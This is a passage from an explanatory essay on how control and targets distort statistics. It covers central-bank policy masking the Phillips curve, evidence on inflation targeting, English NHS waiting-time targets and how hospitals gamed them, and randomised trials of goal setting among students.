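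Weinberger replies that the city example leaves out a variable, the city's policy, which ties the number of police to the effect of the roads. Among cities with different policies, better roads and deaths would be correlated, so faithfulness holds in the larger model. But in *Homeostasis and the Faithless Foundations of Causal Inference* (2023), he argues that the governor, a feedback device, violates faithfulness without any cancelling paths. He argues that such cases are probably widespread, though he does not think they defeat causal inference.

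His reply about the city also suggests looking for variation in the aim. In one of Kennaway's simulations, the setting R varied randomly and independently of the disturbances. The controlled variable followed R closely, and the correlation between output and controlled variable rose from zero to 0.72. An observer can see what a heater does when somebody keeps turning the dial. If the dial never moves, the observer can still try to change the room temperature and see whether it responds. Kennaway describes a test of this kind, in which a disturbance that should have an effect has almost none, which suggests that something is opposing it. The observer then looks for what else changed.

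### Why the Phillips curve seemed to disappear

The Phillips curve is a relationship in which inflation is higher when the economy is running hot. Economists often measure this by the output gap, the percentage difference between actual output and the output the economy can sustain. Central banks rely on the relationship when they raise interest rates to reduce spending and output, expecting inflation to fall. But by the 2010s, inflation in countries such as the United States seemed to have little to do with the output gap, and some economists concluded that the curve had weakened or disappeared.

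McLeay and Tenreyro (2019), in *Optimal Inflation and the Identification of the Phillips Curve*, argue that good monetary policy would produce exactly these data even if the curve were in perfect health. Both of them worked at the Bank of England, whose models rely on the curve, so they had some interest in defending it, but readers can check the argument for themselves. It is easiest to follow for a single period, leaving out expectations. Let p be inflation measured from its target, x the output gap, and u a cost shock, such as a jump in the oil price, that raises inflation at any given level of output:

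p = k·x + u

The true slope of the Phillips curve is k, which is positive. The central bank dislikes both inflation away from target and output away from its sustainable level, and it chooses x to minimise

p² + L·x²

where L is the weight it gives to output. Replace p with k·x + u, differentiate with respect to x, and set the result to zero:

2k(k·x + u) + 2L·x = 0

The expression in brackets is p again, so k·p + L·x = 0, or

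p = −(L/k)·x

Every pair of inflation and output that the bank brings about lies on this line, which slopes downward. Combining it with the Phillips curve gives the outcomes for a given shock:

x = −k·u/(k² + L)

p = L·u/(k² + L)

With k = 0.5 and L = 0.25, these become x = −u and p = 0.5u. Suppose a cost shock adds 2 points to inflation. If the bank does nothing, inflation is 2 points above target and the loss is 4. Bringing inflation back to target would take an output gap of −4%, and the loss would again be 4 (0.25 × 16). The best choice is a gap of −2%, which leaves inflation 1 point above target and reduces the loss to 2. After a favourable shock of the same size, the gap is +2% and inflation is 1 point below target. An economist who draws a line through these points finds a slope of −0.5, although the true slope is +0.5.

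The estimate reflects the bank's choices, not how prices respond to output. Booms and slumps in spending could have revealed the true slope, but the bank keeps them out of the data. A surge in spending pushes both output and inflation above where the bank wants them, so the bank offsets it completely. Only the effects of cost shocks remain, because they force the bank to trade off inflation against output. A bank that cared only about inflation (L = 0) would keep p at zero, and its data would look like the perfect thermostat's.

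Real central banks make forecasting errors and act with delays. In the model, this means adding an error e to the bank's rule, so that p = −(L/k)·x − e. With the same values of k and L, x = −u − e and p = 0.5u − 0.5e. If the errors are independent of the cost shocks, then

observed slope = 0.5 × (variance of e − variance of u) / (variance of e + variance of u)

When the bank's errors dominate, the observed slope is close to the true +0.5. It is zero when errors and cost shocks vary equally, and close to −0.5 when errors are rare. As the bank makes fewer errors, the observed Phillips curve therefore flattens and then reverses, even though prices respond to output as they did before.

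McLeay and Tenreyro find the same result in simulations of a fuller model, in which expected future inflation also matters. The true slope was 0.1275. The estimated slope was −0.17 when cost shocks dominated, −0.09 when the two kinds of shock had equal variance, and +0.25 when policy errors dominated. Controlling for expectations made the last estimate almost exactly right.

American history fits this fairly well. McLeay and Tenreyro plot inflation against the gap between unemployment and its estimated sustainable rate, so a Phillips curve should appear as a negative slope. The slope was −0.94 up to 1971, when fiscal and monetary policy let the economy overheat. It was −2.27 from 1981 to 1983, when Federal Reserve chairman Paul Volcker deliberately raised interest rates and accepted a recession to reduce inflation. During the rest of his term the slope was 0.01, and under Alan Greenspan it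 was 0.15. These are simple plots, and the steepest slope comes from only twelve quarters of data.

McLeay and Tenreyro suggest that the disappearance may be an example of Goodhart's law. It fits Goodhart's wording, because a statistical regularity collapses when a central bank uses it for control. But here the regularity disappears because the control works, and the bank can still rely on the underlying causal relationship. Under the British money targets, by contrast, velocity itself changed unpredictably.

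Good policy could also hide a working relationship between money and incomes. McLeay and Tenreyro trace this argument to Kareken and Solow, who pointed out in 1963 that if monetary policy kept national income perfectly stable, money and income would appear unrelated however strongly money affected income. The argument does not explain the British failure of the 1970s, because incomes and prices were far from stable then.

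### Finding the relationship in American cities

The Federal Reserve sets one interest rate for the whole United States. If Detroit has a slump while the rest of the country is doing well, the Federal Reserve does not cut rates to help Detroit, so the slump's effect on local prices should remain visible. Economists can therefore compare cities as a substitute for an experiment in which someone deliberately changes economic conditions.

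McLeay and Tenreyro compared core inflation, which excludes food and energy, with unemployment in 28 metropolitan areas, using half-yearly figures from 1990 to 2017. They controlled for past inflation and for the inflation that households in the wider region expected. In the pooled data, each extra percentage point of unemployment was associated with inflation 0.15 points lower. The difference grew to 0.27 points when they removed the effects of anything common to all the areas in a given year, including national interest rates, and to 0.38 points when they also controlled for lasting differences between areas. Their estimates from national data since 1990 ranged from about 0.01 to 0.20 points.

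The argument predicts this steepening, but monetary policy may not explain all of it. Removing each year's common factors also removes nationwide oil shocks and changes in the sustainable rate of unemployment, which would blur the relationship under any policy. The method also accounts poorly for local expectations, because the survey covers only four large regions.

Other work suggests that the true slope has changed too. McLeay and Tenreyro cite Barnichon and Mesters, who isolated movements in the output gap caused by unexpected changes in monetary policy. Their estimated Phillips curve was much steeper than ordinary methods give, but still flatter after 1990 than before. For American wages, Galí and Gambetti similarly found both a bias from policy and a real flattening of the curve. The apparent flattening therefore probably reflects both the effect of policy on the data and a weaker underlying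 relationship.

A central bank might misread a flat curve as evidence that output hardly affects inflation. It would then conclude that reducing inflation requires an enormous loss of output, and it might tolerate more inflation than it should.

### Does announcing a target lower inflation?

A central bank can control inflation well without publishing a target, as the Federal Reserve did for many years before it adopted an explicit 2% target in 2012. Testing whether the announcement itself makes a difference therefore requires a comparison with countries that had no target.

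The best-known comparison is Laurence Ball and Niamh Sheridan's *Does Inflation Targeting Matter?* (2005), which covers twenty members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Seven of them adopted inflation targets in the early 1990s and thirteen did not. Inflation fell in both groups, and fell further in the countries with targets. But those countries had started with higher inflation, so regression to the mean would have produced a larger fall even without targets.

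If inflation everywhere tended to move halfway back toward 4%, for example, it would fall 3 percentage points in a country that started at 10% and only 1 point in a country that started at 6%, with or without a target.

Ball and Sheridan's solution was to relate the change in each country's inflation both to whether it had a target and to how high its inflation had been before. This in effect compares countries with similar starting points. They then found no evidence that targets had improved performance on inflation, output or interest rates.

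With only twenty countries, they could easily have missed a moderate benefit. Their correction also assumes that high inflation was equally temporary everywhere. If some countries had high inflation because of lasting faults in how they ran monetary policy, it would not have fallen by itself, and the correction would attribute to chance part of the fall that the target or the reforms that came with it caused.

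Mark Gertler, who commented on the paper when it appeared, objected to the comparison group. He argued that many of the countries without a formal target were by then running monetary policy in much the same way as those with one. If so, nearly every country in the study was aiming at low and stable inflation, so the study could not show whether that aim matters, only whether calling the policy an inflation target adds anything. For rich countries in the 1990s, the label seems to have added little.

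Emerging economies offer a sharper contrast, because many began with high inflation and central banks that few people trusted. Gonçalves and Salles applied Ball and Sheridan's method to 36 of them in *Inflation targeting in emerging economies* (2008). Inflation fell further in the countries that adopted targets, even after the correction for starting points, and their growth became less volatile. Brito and Bystedt (2010) disputed this in a paper with the same main title. Inflation was falling across the developing world in these years, and the apparent benefits shrank when they allowed for changes common to all the countries. They found lower growth under the targets and no evidence of better overall performance.

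Countries also chose when to adopt a target, often as part of a wider reform that might include making the central bank independent or ending a fixed exchange rate. Correcting for past inflation cannot separate the effect of the target from the effects of the other changes. The evidence that targets lower inflation is stronger for emerging economies than for rich ones, but the question remains unsettled for both.

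### How a target can work through expectations

A published target can affect inflation directly if people believe it. Firms that expect prices in general to rise by 2% will tend to raise their own prices by about that much, and workers will ask for wages to match. The one-period model left this out. Let E be the inflation people expect, measured from the target:

p = k·x + E + u

Suppose there is no cost shock, but people expect inflation to be 2 points above target. With k = 0.5, hitting the target requires an output gap of −4%. If people had expected inflation to be on target, no loss of output would have been necessary. This is the main argument for announcing a number, since people's belief in a target helps bring it about.

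Belief also depends on what people think the bank will do if they are wrong. The bank in the earlier example treats E like a cost shock, so it accepts a gap of −2% and inflation comes out 1 point above target. If people next expect 1 point, the result is half a point, and expectations gradually return to the target, though output is lost in the meantime. But if the bank refused to let output fall, p would equal E and any expectation would confirm itself, just as depositors' fear of a bank run can cause one.

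In McLeay and Tenreyro's fuller model, a central bank benefits if people trust its promises. It can announce that it will hold output down for some time after a cost shock has passed, which immediately lowers expected inflation and so reduces the damage while the shock lasts. Once the shock is over, however, the bank would prefer to break the promise. A published number helps because it makes a broken promise easier to see.

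Inflation expectations are anchored when people keep expecting inflation to return to target, whatever the latest figures are. Anchoring is another explanation for a flat Phillips curve, because inflation falls less in a slump if expectations stay at the target than if people come to expect ever lower inflation. McLeay and Tenreyro note that economists more often credit monetary policy with flattening the curve in this way, and that their own argument holds even if expectations play no part.

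Economists can use bond prices to test for anchoring. Some government bonds make payments that rise with prices, while others make fixed payments. The difference between their yields reflects the inflation investors expect, plus a premium for the risk of being wrong. Comparing bonds that mature at different times gives this figure for a single year far in the future. If investors trust the target, news about this month's employment or prices should not change the inflation they expect ten years from now.

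Refet Gürkaynak, Andrew Levin and Eric Swanson applied this test to the United States, Britain and Sweden in *Does Inflation Targeting Anchor Long-Run Inflation Expectations?* (2010). In the United States, which then had no explicit target, the far-ahead figure responded significantly to economic news. In Britain it did so before 1997 but not afterwards. Data from Sweden, which also had a target, supported the same conclusion.

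Britain had had an inflation target since 1992, but the Bank of England only gained the power to set interest rates without the government's approval in 1997. Publishing a target had apparently not been enough to steady expectations while investors suspected that ministers might ignore it. Steady expectations do not imply lower average inflation, since American inflation was also low in these years. The evidence from bonds is therefore compatible with Ball and Sheridan's result.

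### The inflation surge after 2021

The surge that began in 2021 was a much harder test. Annual inflation reached 9.1% in the United States in June 2022, and in October of that year it reached 11.1% in Britain and 10.6% in the euro area. If people had stopped believing in the targets, they might have built high inflation into wages and prices for years, as many did in the 1970s. Instead, inflation fell most of the way back by 2024, and unemployment in the United States rose only modestly.

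In *What Caused the US Pandemic-Era Inflation?* (2025), Ben Bernanke and Olivier Blanchard attribute most of the surge in American inflation to shocks that raised prices for a given level of wages, such as costlier energy and shortages of particular goods. Inflation from such shocks fades once the affected prices stop rising, unless it has already raised wages and long-term inflation expectations. In August 2025 Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, said that long-term expectations still appeared well anchored, even though American inflation had been above 2% for more than four years.

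It is hard to say how much of this the targets achieved. The shocks would have faded somewhat anyway, and central banks also raised interest rates steeply. The Federal Reserve took its main rate from near zero to above 5% in about sixteen months. These increases may be why people kept expecting low inflation, and a bank without a published target could have raised rates just as steeply. By 2021 almost every large rich economy had a numerical target or something close to one, so there were hardly any without one to compare them with.

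Households' expectations were also less steady than bond investors'. In the University of Michigan's survey, Americans' expectations for inflation over the next five to ten years stayed at around 3% a year during the surge. They rose to 4.4% in April 2025, after the government announced large new tariffs, while the expectations implied by bond prices hardly moved. If the firms and workers who set prices and wages have expectations closer to those of households than to those of investors, expectations were less firmly anchored than bond prices suggested.

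## Waiting-time targets in English hospitals

Hospital waiting times allow a better comparison than inflation targets do. In the early 2000s the English government set limits on how long patients could wait and punished managers whose hospitals exceeded them. Scotland, whose health service had followed the same policies until 1999, set its own limit but did not punish hospitals for exceeding it.

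### Three limits and the penalties for missing them

The National Health Service (NHS) is funded by taxes and mostly free to patients, so high demand leads to queues instead of higher prices. In 2000 the government announced that by the end of March 2001 nobody in England should wait more than 18 months for a planned hospital admission, such as for a hip replacement. It then lowered the limit three months at a time, reaching six months in December 2005.

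Emergency departments had to admit, discharge or transfer 98% of patients within four hours of arrival. This target took full effect in December 2004, and the government lowered it to 95% in November 2010. Ambulance services had to reach 75% of immediately life-threatening (category A) calls within eight minutes. That target dated from 1996 but only became a key part of the services' published ratings in 2002–03.

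The main pressure came from the star ratings that the Department of Health gave each NHS trust (an organisation that runs services such as hospitals or ambulances) every year from 2001. The ratings depended heavily on a few key targets. Managers of trusts with poor ratings could lose their jobs, while those with good ratings gained more freedom from central control. Critics called the system "targets and terror". Fines came later, and in 2011–12 a hospital that missed the four-hour target in a given week paid about $300 for each patient who had stayed too long, roughly twice what it earned from an average emergency patient.

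Official figures collected in *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) show that reported performance improved quickly. The share of emergency patients who spent more than four hours in the department fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% by the spring of 2004. Some ambulance services reached just 40% of category A calls in time in 1999–2000, and three years later the worst of them reached nearly 70%. In March 2003 England reported almost nobody waiting more than a year for planned admission, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

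### Why the share seen in time can mislead

These figures count how many patients fall on each side of a line, and that number can improve without patients waiting any less on average. Suppose an emergency department sees ten patients, and then changes how it works to meet a four-hour target:

| | Time in the department (hours) | Within four hours | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 5, 5, 5, 6, 8 | 50% | 4 hours |
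| After | 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 6, 11 | 80% | 4 hours |

The staff have hurried three patients, who each leave after four hours instead of five. They found the time by neglecting the patient who would have waited eight hours and now waits eleven. That patient was going to miss the target anyway, so the extra three hours do not affect the reported figure.

The department could also have found the time by working harder, and the average wait would then have fallen. The share would be 80% either way, so telling the two cases apart requires looking at the whole range of waits.

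### England compared with Scotland

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) compared waits for planned treatment in England and Scotland. They subtracted the change in Scottish waits from the change in English waits over the same period, after the English targets began. This removes the effect of anything that affected both countries equally, such as a new surgical technique. They used hospital admission records from April 1997 to March 2004 and left out 1999–2000, when responsibility for health policy was moving to Scotland.

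On this measure, the targets cut the average English wait by 13 days. The wait that one patient in ten exceeded fell by 55 days, and the wait that one in four exceeded fell by 11. The median did not change detectably, and the shortest waits grew by about a day. The long waits fell most, as the government intended, and the average fell too, unlike in the invented department.

These falls are relative to Scotland, where waits got longer. The study's estimates imply that the wait exceeded by one patient in ten fell by about three weeks in England and rose by about five weeks in Scotland. More than half of the 55 days therefore depends on assuming that English waits would otherwise have lengthened as Scotland's did. This assumption is reasonable because waits in Wales and Northern Ireland followed a similar path to Scotland's, but nobody can check it directly.

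England also started with much longer waits than Scotland, so regression to the mean could account for some of the fall. Propper and colleagues found that the two countries' trends before 2000 were mostly similar. The longest English waits had begun to shorten in the two years before the policy, but by much less than afterwards. Rising health spending could also explain some of the fall, but the estimated effects grew slightly when the researchers controlled for spending, staffing and the population's need for care.

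They then compared English hospitals with one another. They measured the pressure on each hospital as the share of its waiting patients who would exceed the limit by the end of the quarter unless it treated them. When that share rose by one percentage point, planned admissions rose by just under 1%. This makes it less likely that some other change in England at the same time caused the difference from Scotland.

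In *Naming & Shaming*, Besley, Bevan and Burchardi (2009) made a similar comparison with Wales, where hospitals also had waiting-time targets. The main difference after 2001 was how the two countries treated hospitals that missed them. English waits also fell relative to Welsh ones, which suggests that the penalties mattered more than the targets themselves.

### Looking for harm and manipulation

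Propper and colleagues looked at the number of emergency admissions and how long planned patients stayed, and found no sign that hospitals had shortened the queue by neglecting other patients. English hospitals admitted 11% more planned patients than the comparison with Scotland would predict, and also added more people to their waiting lists. Deaths within 30 days of admission fell relative to Scotland, both overall and among heart attack patients. The targets may not have caused this fall, because in the comparison between English hospitals, death rates had no clear relationship to pressure from the target.

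Doctors had complained that managers made them treat minor cases before urgent ones to keep the minor ones under the limit. The share of urgent patients admitted within two weeks fell slightly in England relative to Scotland, but the two countries had begun to diverge before the policy, so the study could not establish whether the policy caused the fall. Waits also did not cluster just below the limit. A patient who had waited nearly 15 months would exceed the next year's limit of 12, so hospitals gained little by delaying treatment until just before the limit.

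The researchers found that hospitals under pressure took more people off the waiting list. A hospital could suspend patients who were not medically ready or could not attend, and time spent suspended did not count towards the wait. It could also remove patients altogether, for reasons such as death or treatment at another hospital. When pressure rose by one percentage point, suspensions rose by about 2% and removals by about 2.7%.

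Over a quarter, a hospital under heavy pressure (at the 90th percentile) admitted about 400 more patients from its waiting list than one under light pressure (at the 10th), removed about 180 more and suspended about 70 more. Many of these changes may have been correct. A hospital that has never checked its list will find people on it who no longer need treatment, and a target gives it a reason to check. Because death rates did not worsen, Propper and colleagues conclude that the removals either corrected the list or were too few to affect patients' health overall. But their measures cover only patients whom hospitals treated, so they might miss people wrongly removed from a list.

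### The spike before four hours

The four-hour target applied to every English emergency department at once, and there are no systematic records of waits from before it, so researchers cannot compare departments with and without the target, or waits before and after it. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) instead uses the timing of departures in records of 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013. The number of patients leaving rises sharply just before four hours and drops just after. Illness would not produce a spike at exactly that point, and there is none in data from a large American hospital.

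Economists call such a pile-up bunching, and first used it to study how people adjust their incomes to tax thresholds. The method assumes that the numbers would change smoothly if there were no threshold. Gruber and colleagues counted departures in ten-minute bands, fitted a curve to the bands before three hours and after 400 minutes, and extended it across the gap to estimate what would have happened without the target. If the curve predicts 1,000 departures in a band and there were 1,800, the target moved 800 patients into that band. Those patients must be missing from later bands, so the researchers chose 400 minutes as the point where the surplus before four hours equals the shortfall after it.

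The target shortened the average visit by an estimated 7 minutes. The estimated reduction was 21 minutes for patients whose visits lasted between 180 and 400 minutes, and 59 minutes for those whose visits the target cut from over four hours to under four.

These estimates rely on the assumption that the target did not affect visits shorter than three hours. If staff had delayed simple cases to rush the slow ones, the curve would be based on distorted data. Gruber and colleagues checked this by looking at times when many patients in the department had been there for nearly four hours. New arrivals who were likely to need more than three hours waited longer at those times, but the researchers found no such effect for those likely to leave sooner.

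To estimate the target's effects on treatment and deaths, the researchers had to account for how it changed the mix of patients leaving just before four hours. Suppose 100 patients leave in the last hour before the limit. Seventy would have left then anyway, and 30% of such patients normally need admission, which makes 21. The other 30 would have left later without the target, and 50% of patients who leave later normally need admission, which makes 15. We would therefore expect 36 admissions even if the target changed no medical decisions. If the hospital admits 40, the target caused four of them.

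By this reasoning, the target raised the share of patients admitted by 4.6 percentage points, or about 12%. Doctors also ordered slightly more tests. The extra admissions brought no detectable increase in procedures or days spent in hospital, which suggests that many were made to end the patient's recorded wait. Because the government pays hospitals for each admission, inpatient payments rose by $126 per patient, or about 5%.

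Deaths within 30 days fell by 0.4 percentage points, or 14% of the rate the researchers would have expected. After a year the reduction was about 3%. If each life saved lasted only one more year and there were no further costs, the policy would have cost about $43,000 per year of life, close to the upper limit British authorities normally accept. Gruber and colleagues kept the estimates of 21 minutes and 14% in the version they published in 2023.

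The weakest assumption is that the patients whom staff hurried were like the others who would have stayed past four hours. If staff had hurried the healthier patients, deaths before the limit would look low for that reason alone. The two groups were similar in age and equally likely to have come by ambulance. The hurried patients had somewhat worse medical histories, which would make the benefit look smaller than it was. Staff also had little opportunity to choose whom to hurry, since a typical department had only three or four patients approaching the limit in any hour.

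The comparison removes only the incentive at four hours. Hospitals also responded to the target by adding staff and installing software that turns a patient's name red on a screen after three hours, and the comparison leaves both in place. It therefore can't show whether the policy as a whole did good or harm.

### Why a crude deadline might save lives

A four-hour deadline could save lives because delay itself can harm patients, even though four hours has no medical significance and a limit that applies equally to a sprained wrist and a suspected stroke seems a poor guide to care. Much of the work in emergency departments is diagnosing patients to find out which specialist they need. A patient with an obvious stab wound gets attention at once under any system, but one with a severe headache and no clear diagnosis may wait for hours while staff watch for changes. Treatment can't begin until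 somebody decides where to send that patient, and a deadline forces staff to decide.

Doctors could in principle do this without a target, but they may not know how much harm a particular delay will do, and nobody in the department sees that harm if the patient dies on a ward two weeks later.

The extra admissions might also have saved lives, so Gruber and colleagues tried to separate their effect from that of the shorter waits. Across 36 groups of diagnoses, the target shortened waits most for the most dangerous conditions, and deaths also fell most for them, but the target's effect on admissions was no larger. They then compared days when the hospital's wards were full with days when they had space. On full days the target caused fewer extra admissions, but waits and deaths fell by about as much. Both results suggest that the shorter waits explain the fall in deaths. In a summary for VoxEU,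 the three researchers caution that these comparisons between groups do not prove cause and effect.

Later research also supports the idea that waiting is dangerous. Scimex's *When emergency department wait times exceed 5 hours, more people die* describes an English study that found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed to between six and eight hours, or about 12 per 1,000. Gruber and colleagues estimate that cutting waits by an average of 21 minutes prevented 4 deaths per 1,000 patients. The studies cover different patients, but this effect seems surprisingly large for such a small change, and the true benefit may well be smaller than 14%.

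A target on a proxy is more likely to help when the proxy is a cause of the outcome as well as a sign of it. Getting a stroke patient to a specialist an hour sooner does some good whatever the hospital's motive, provided the wait is actually shorter and not just recorded as shorter.

### Ambulances at eight minutes

Some of the recorded improvements in ambulance response times were false. If crews record their times honestly, the number of calls reached in each successive minute should decline fairly smoothly. Bevan and Hood describe an official inspection that found a spike at eight minutes in some services' records, with suspiciously few calls between eight and nine. The inspectors found evidence in a third of ambulance services that staff had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit.

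This looks much like the spike before four hours, and Bevan and Hood list an early version of that spike among their evidence of gaming. Bunching shows that people responded to a threshold, but not whether they changed the waits or the records. Gruber and colleagues had reasons to think that most of the four-hour spike came from real changes in waits. Staff who invent times tend to favour certain final digits, and the digits in the records suggested that fewer than 1% were false. Admissions and tests also jumped at four hours, even after allowing for the mix of patients. Nearly a quarter of hospitals missed the target by less than two percentage points, though a little more falsification would have spared them the fines. An ambulance service has fewer honest ways to produce a spike, since a crew can't easily speed up only the journeys that would have taken eight and a half minutes.

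Ambulance services could also improve their figures through their decisions about which calls counted as life-threatening. The proportion ranged from under 10% to over 50% across services. Some services allegedly moved their depots from the countryside to towns, where a crew can reach more people within eight minutes, leaving rural patients to wait longer.

Staff in emergency departments cancelled operations and brought in extra colleagues for the period when officials measured performance. Some hospitals kept patients outside in ambulances until they were confident of dealing with them within four hours. Gruber and colleagues' data would miss such delays, because the clock starts when a patient enters the department. In 2004–05 hospitals reported that 96% of patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in a national survey recalled doing so. Some may have misremembered,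 but such errors would have to be very common to explain the whole gap.

The worst case was in planned care, where the eye department of a large hospital met its target for new patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result. Propper and colleagues measured harm by counting deaths, which would not detect these injuries.

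Bevan and Hood accept that reported performance improved dramatically, but argue that nobody could know how much of the improvement was real, because the government never audited the figures systematically. The studies they cite found manipulation in 7% to 33% of organisations. That is too common to dismiss, though it would not by itself explain why long waits fell so much further in England than in Scotland. The later evidence from admission records suggests that much of the improvement in planned treatment was real, but there is no comparable evidence for the ambulance figures.

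The NHS eventually replaced the eight-minute target. Public Finance's *Flawed targets and the ambulance service* explains that the new limit for the most urgent calls was seven minutes, and that the clock stopped only when the right kind of vehicle arrived. The old system had set no target for less urgent patients, some of whom waited several hours.

### The waiting list in 2026

English hospitals now fall far short of the emergency and planned-care standards. In December 2025, 73.8% of emergency patients left within four hours, according to The Independent's *What the latest NHS hospital figures for England show*. The government's interim goal was 78% by March 2026. The number of people who waited more than 12 hours for a bed after a doctor had decided to admit them reached a record in 2025. The four-hour figure, like the one for the invented department, does not measure how long the remaining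 quarter of patients waited.

The current standard for planned care is that 92% of people on the waiting list should have waited less than 18 weeks. In *NHS elective performance at 5-year high amid record demand*, NHS England announced in November 2026 that the share was almost 66% in September, the highest in five years. In *Latest NHS England PR spin misfires as resources fall short of demand*, published on a website that campaigns for the NHS, Lister (2026) called the improvement very small. The government has promised to meet the standard by July 2029.

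NHS England said this progress came despite a record number of new referrals. But a surge in referrals at first raises the share of patients who have waited less than 18 weeks, because the new patients have only just joined the list. If 66 of 100 people on a list have waited less than 18 weeks and five more join, the share rises to 68% without anyone receiving treatment.

The list itself has also shrunk, from a peak of 7.77 million treatments in September 2023 to 7.31 million in November 2025, including a fall of about 90,000 in the final month. The Independent's *NHS waiting list falls to lowest level in almost three years* reported two explanations. Wes Streeting, then the Health Secretary, credited investment, staff effort and extra evening and weekend appointments. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health research institute, replied that the balance between referrals and treatments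 had hardly changed for months, so a large part of the recent reductions was probably due to something other than more treatment, such as "data cleaning", in which hospitals check their lists and delete entries that should not be there.

Her reasoning follows from how a list works:

change in the list = new referrals − treatments − other removals

Suppose that in one month 1,000 people join a hospital's waiting list, and the hospital treats 970 people from the list and removes another 110 after checking it. The list falls by 80, even though the hospital treated fewer people than joined. Without the checks, it would have grown by 30.

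Removing people from the list can also improve the 18-week figure. In November 2025, 62% of people on the list had waited less than 18 weeks, and the goal for March was 65%. A hospital with 62 such patients out of 100 could reach that goal by removing five of the other 38 who no longer need treatment. The share would rise to 62 out of 95, just over 65%, without any patient being seen sooner.

Removing these entries is right if the checks are sound, because people die, pay for private treatment or appear on a list twice, and an accurate list helps a hospital plan. But these removals correct an earlier overcount and are not evidence of more care. If the checks are careless, some of the people removed still need treatment and will have to start again. Scobie's argument gives good reason to doubt that treatment explains the whole fall, but neither Scobie nor Streeting gave a figure for removals,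 so their exchange does not show how large the effect is. To settle the question, NHS England would have to publish removals separately from treatments, with the reason for each, and somebody would need to follow up a sample of the people removed to check whether they still needed care.

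## Goals set for students in randomised trials

Many self-improvement books and talks tell a story about the Yale class of 1953 or, in some versions, Harvard Business School. In the story, researchers surveyed the graduating students and found that 3% had specific written goals for their futures. Twenty years later, according to the version in O'Reilly's *Goal Setting*, a chapter of a management book, that 3% had more wealth than the other 97% combined. In other versions, they earned ten times as much as classmates without clear goals.

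Nobody has found the study. In *Goals Research Summary* (2020), the psychologist Gail Matthews reports that she and Steven Kraus of Harvard searched the research literature, that the magazine Fast Company also investigated, and that no such study took place. Yale checked its records and asked its administrators, and RapidBI, a management website, quotes the university's conclusion that nobody could recall a survey of that class or any other. The claim about wealth is also hard to believe, because it would mean that the average student with goals had more than 32 times the wealth of the average classmate without them.

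Even a real survey with this result would not show that writing down goals makes people rich. A student whose family owned a bank could easily write down the specific goal of running one, and would probably have become rich anyway. To find out whether goals help, researchers have to randomly choose which students they ask to set them.

### Two experiments in an economics course

*Using Goals to Motivate College Students* (Clark, Gill and colleagues, 2018) reports a randomised trial of goal setting among 3,971 undergraduates in an introductory economics course at a large American public university. When a student agreed to take part, a computer randomly assigned them to course surveys that either asked them to set goals or did not. The goals were private and carried no reward, but students who set them received reminders.

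In 2013–14, students set a goal for their letter grade in the course in the first semester and for their score on each exam in the second. In 2014–15, students set a goal for how many of five practice exams to complete before each of the three exams. Students without goals could take the same practice exams and received the same emails about them, without the goal reminder.

| | Grade goals | Practice goals |
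|---|---|---|
| Students in the experiment | 1,967 | 2,004 |
| Average goal | 89.5 points out of 100 | 4.05 practice exams out of 5 |
| Average result of students with goals | 78.4 points | 3.14 practice exams |
| Share of goals met | 24% | 53% |
| Effect on practice exams completed, out of 15 | not recorded | +0.49 |
| Effect on average course score, out of 100 | +0.30 | +0.74 |

Practice goals clearly increased practice. Students without goals completed 8.6 practice exams on average, and the extra half an exam raised that by about 6%. The effect on scores is less certain. If practice goals did nothing, chance would produce a difference in average scores at least this large about 9% of the time. The median score rose by slightly more, 1.04 points, and chance would produce a rise at least that large about 2% of the time. In the 2020 journal version, Clark and colleagues call the effect on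 course performance "marginally significant". The effect of grade goals was well within what chance would produce.

The experiments do not establish that practice goals work better than grade goals. The two effects on average scores differ by 0.44 points, and the standard errors imply a margin of error of more than a point either way. The experiments also took place in different years, and students had to download the practice exams in one but could complete them online in the other. Clark and colleagues did not design the study to compare the two kinds of goal, and they advise caution about doing so.

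The grade experiment also shows how a study like the supposed Yale survey could mislead. Among students who set grade goals, those with higher goals got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.20 even after the researchers allowed for earlier grades, test scores and other characteristics. Yet asking students to set such goals made little or no difference to their scores. The most likely explanation is that students who expected to do well set higher goals. The experiment does not quite prove this, because the researchers randomised whether students set a goal, not how high they set it. Ambitious goals could have helped some students while modest goals held others back, and the two effects could have cancelled out.

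### Self-control, overconfidence and luck

Clark and colleagues explain the results with a model in which students are present-biased, meaning that they give extra weight to what they feel now. Let e be the amount of studying. The effort lowers the student's utility by e²/2 at the time, and the better grade raises it by e later. A present-biased student multiplies everything that is not immediate by β, a number below 1.

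At the start of the term, both the effort and the grade are in the future, so the student plans to maximise

β(e − e²/2)

and the best plan is e = 1. When the time comes to study, the effort is immediate and only the grade is still in the future, so the student maximises

βe − e²/2

and chooses e = β. With β = 0.7, the student does 70% of the planned work.

Goals help because people dislike falling short of them. Suppose each unit of shortfall feels as bad as losing 0.2 units of benefit. Students with a practice goal feel the shortfall when they stop studying, so the reward for a little more work rises from 0.7 to 0.9, and they choose e = 0.9 (if the goal is at least that high). With a grade goal, the disappointment comes only with the results, so students discount it to 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 and choose e = 0.84.

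With these invented numbers, the delay weakens the goal by less than a third, which would be too little to explain why grade goals did almost nothing. Clark and colleagues suggest two further reasons. Students may overestimate how much their work will raise their grade, and so do too little to reach the goal. Grades are also uncertain, since illness or an unlucky choice of questions can make students miss a goal however hard they work. A student who expects this may set a lower goal to avoid disappointment, and a lower goal motivates less. Neither problem affects a practice goal much, because students control how many practice exams they complete and the teacher has already chosen a task that is likely to help.

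Students in the experiment do not appear to have lowered their grade goals, since the average goal was 11 points above the average result. Clark and colleagues reply that students may have reported an aspiration and privately aimed lower. That is possible, but it makes this part of the explanation hard to check.

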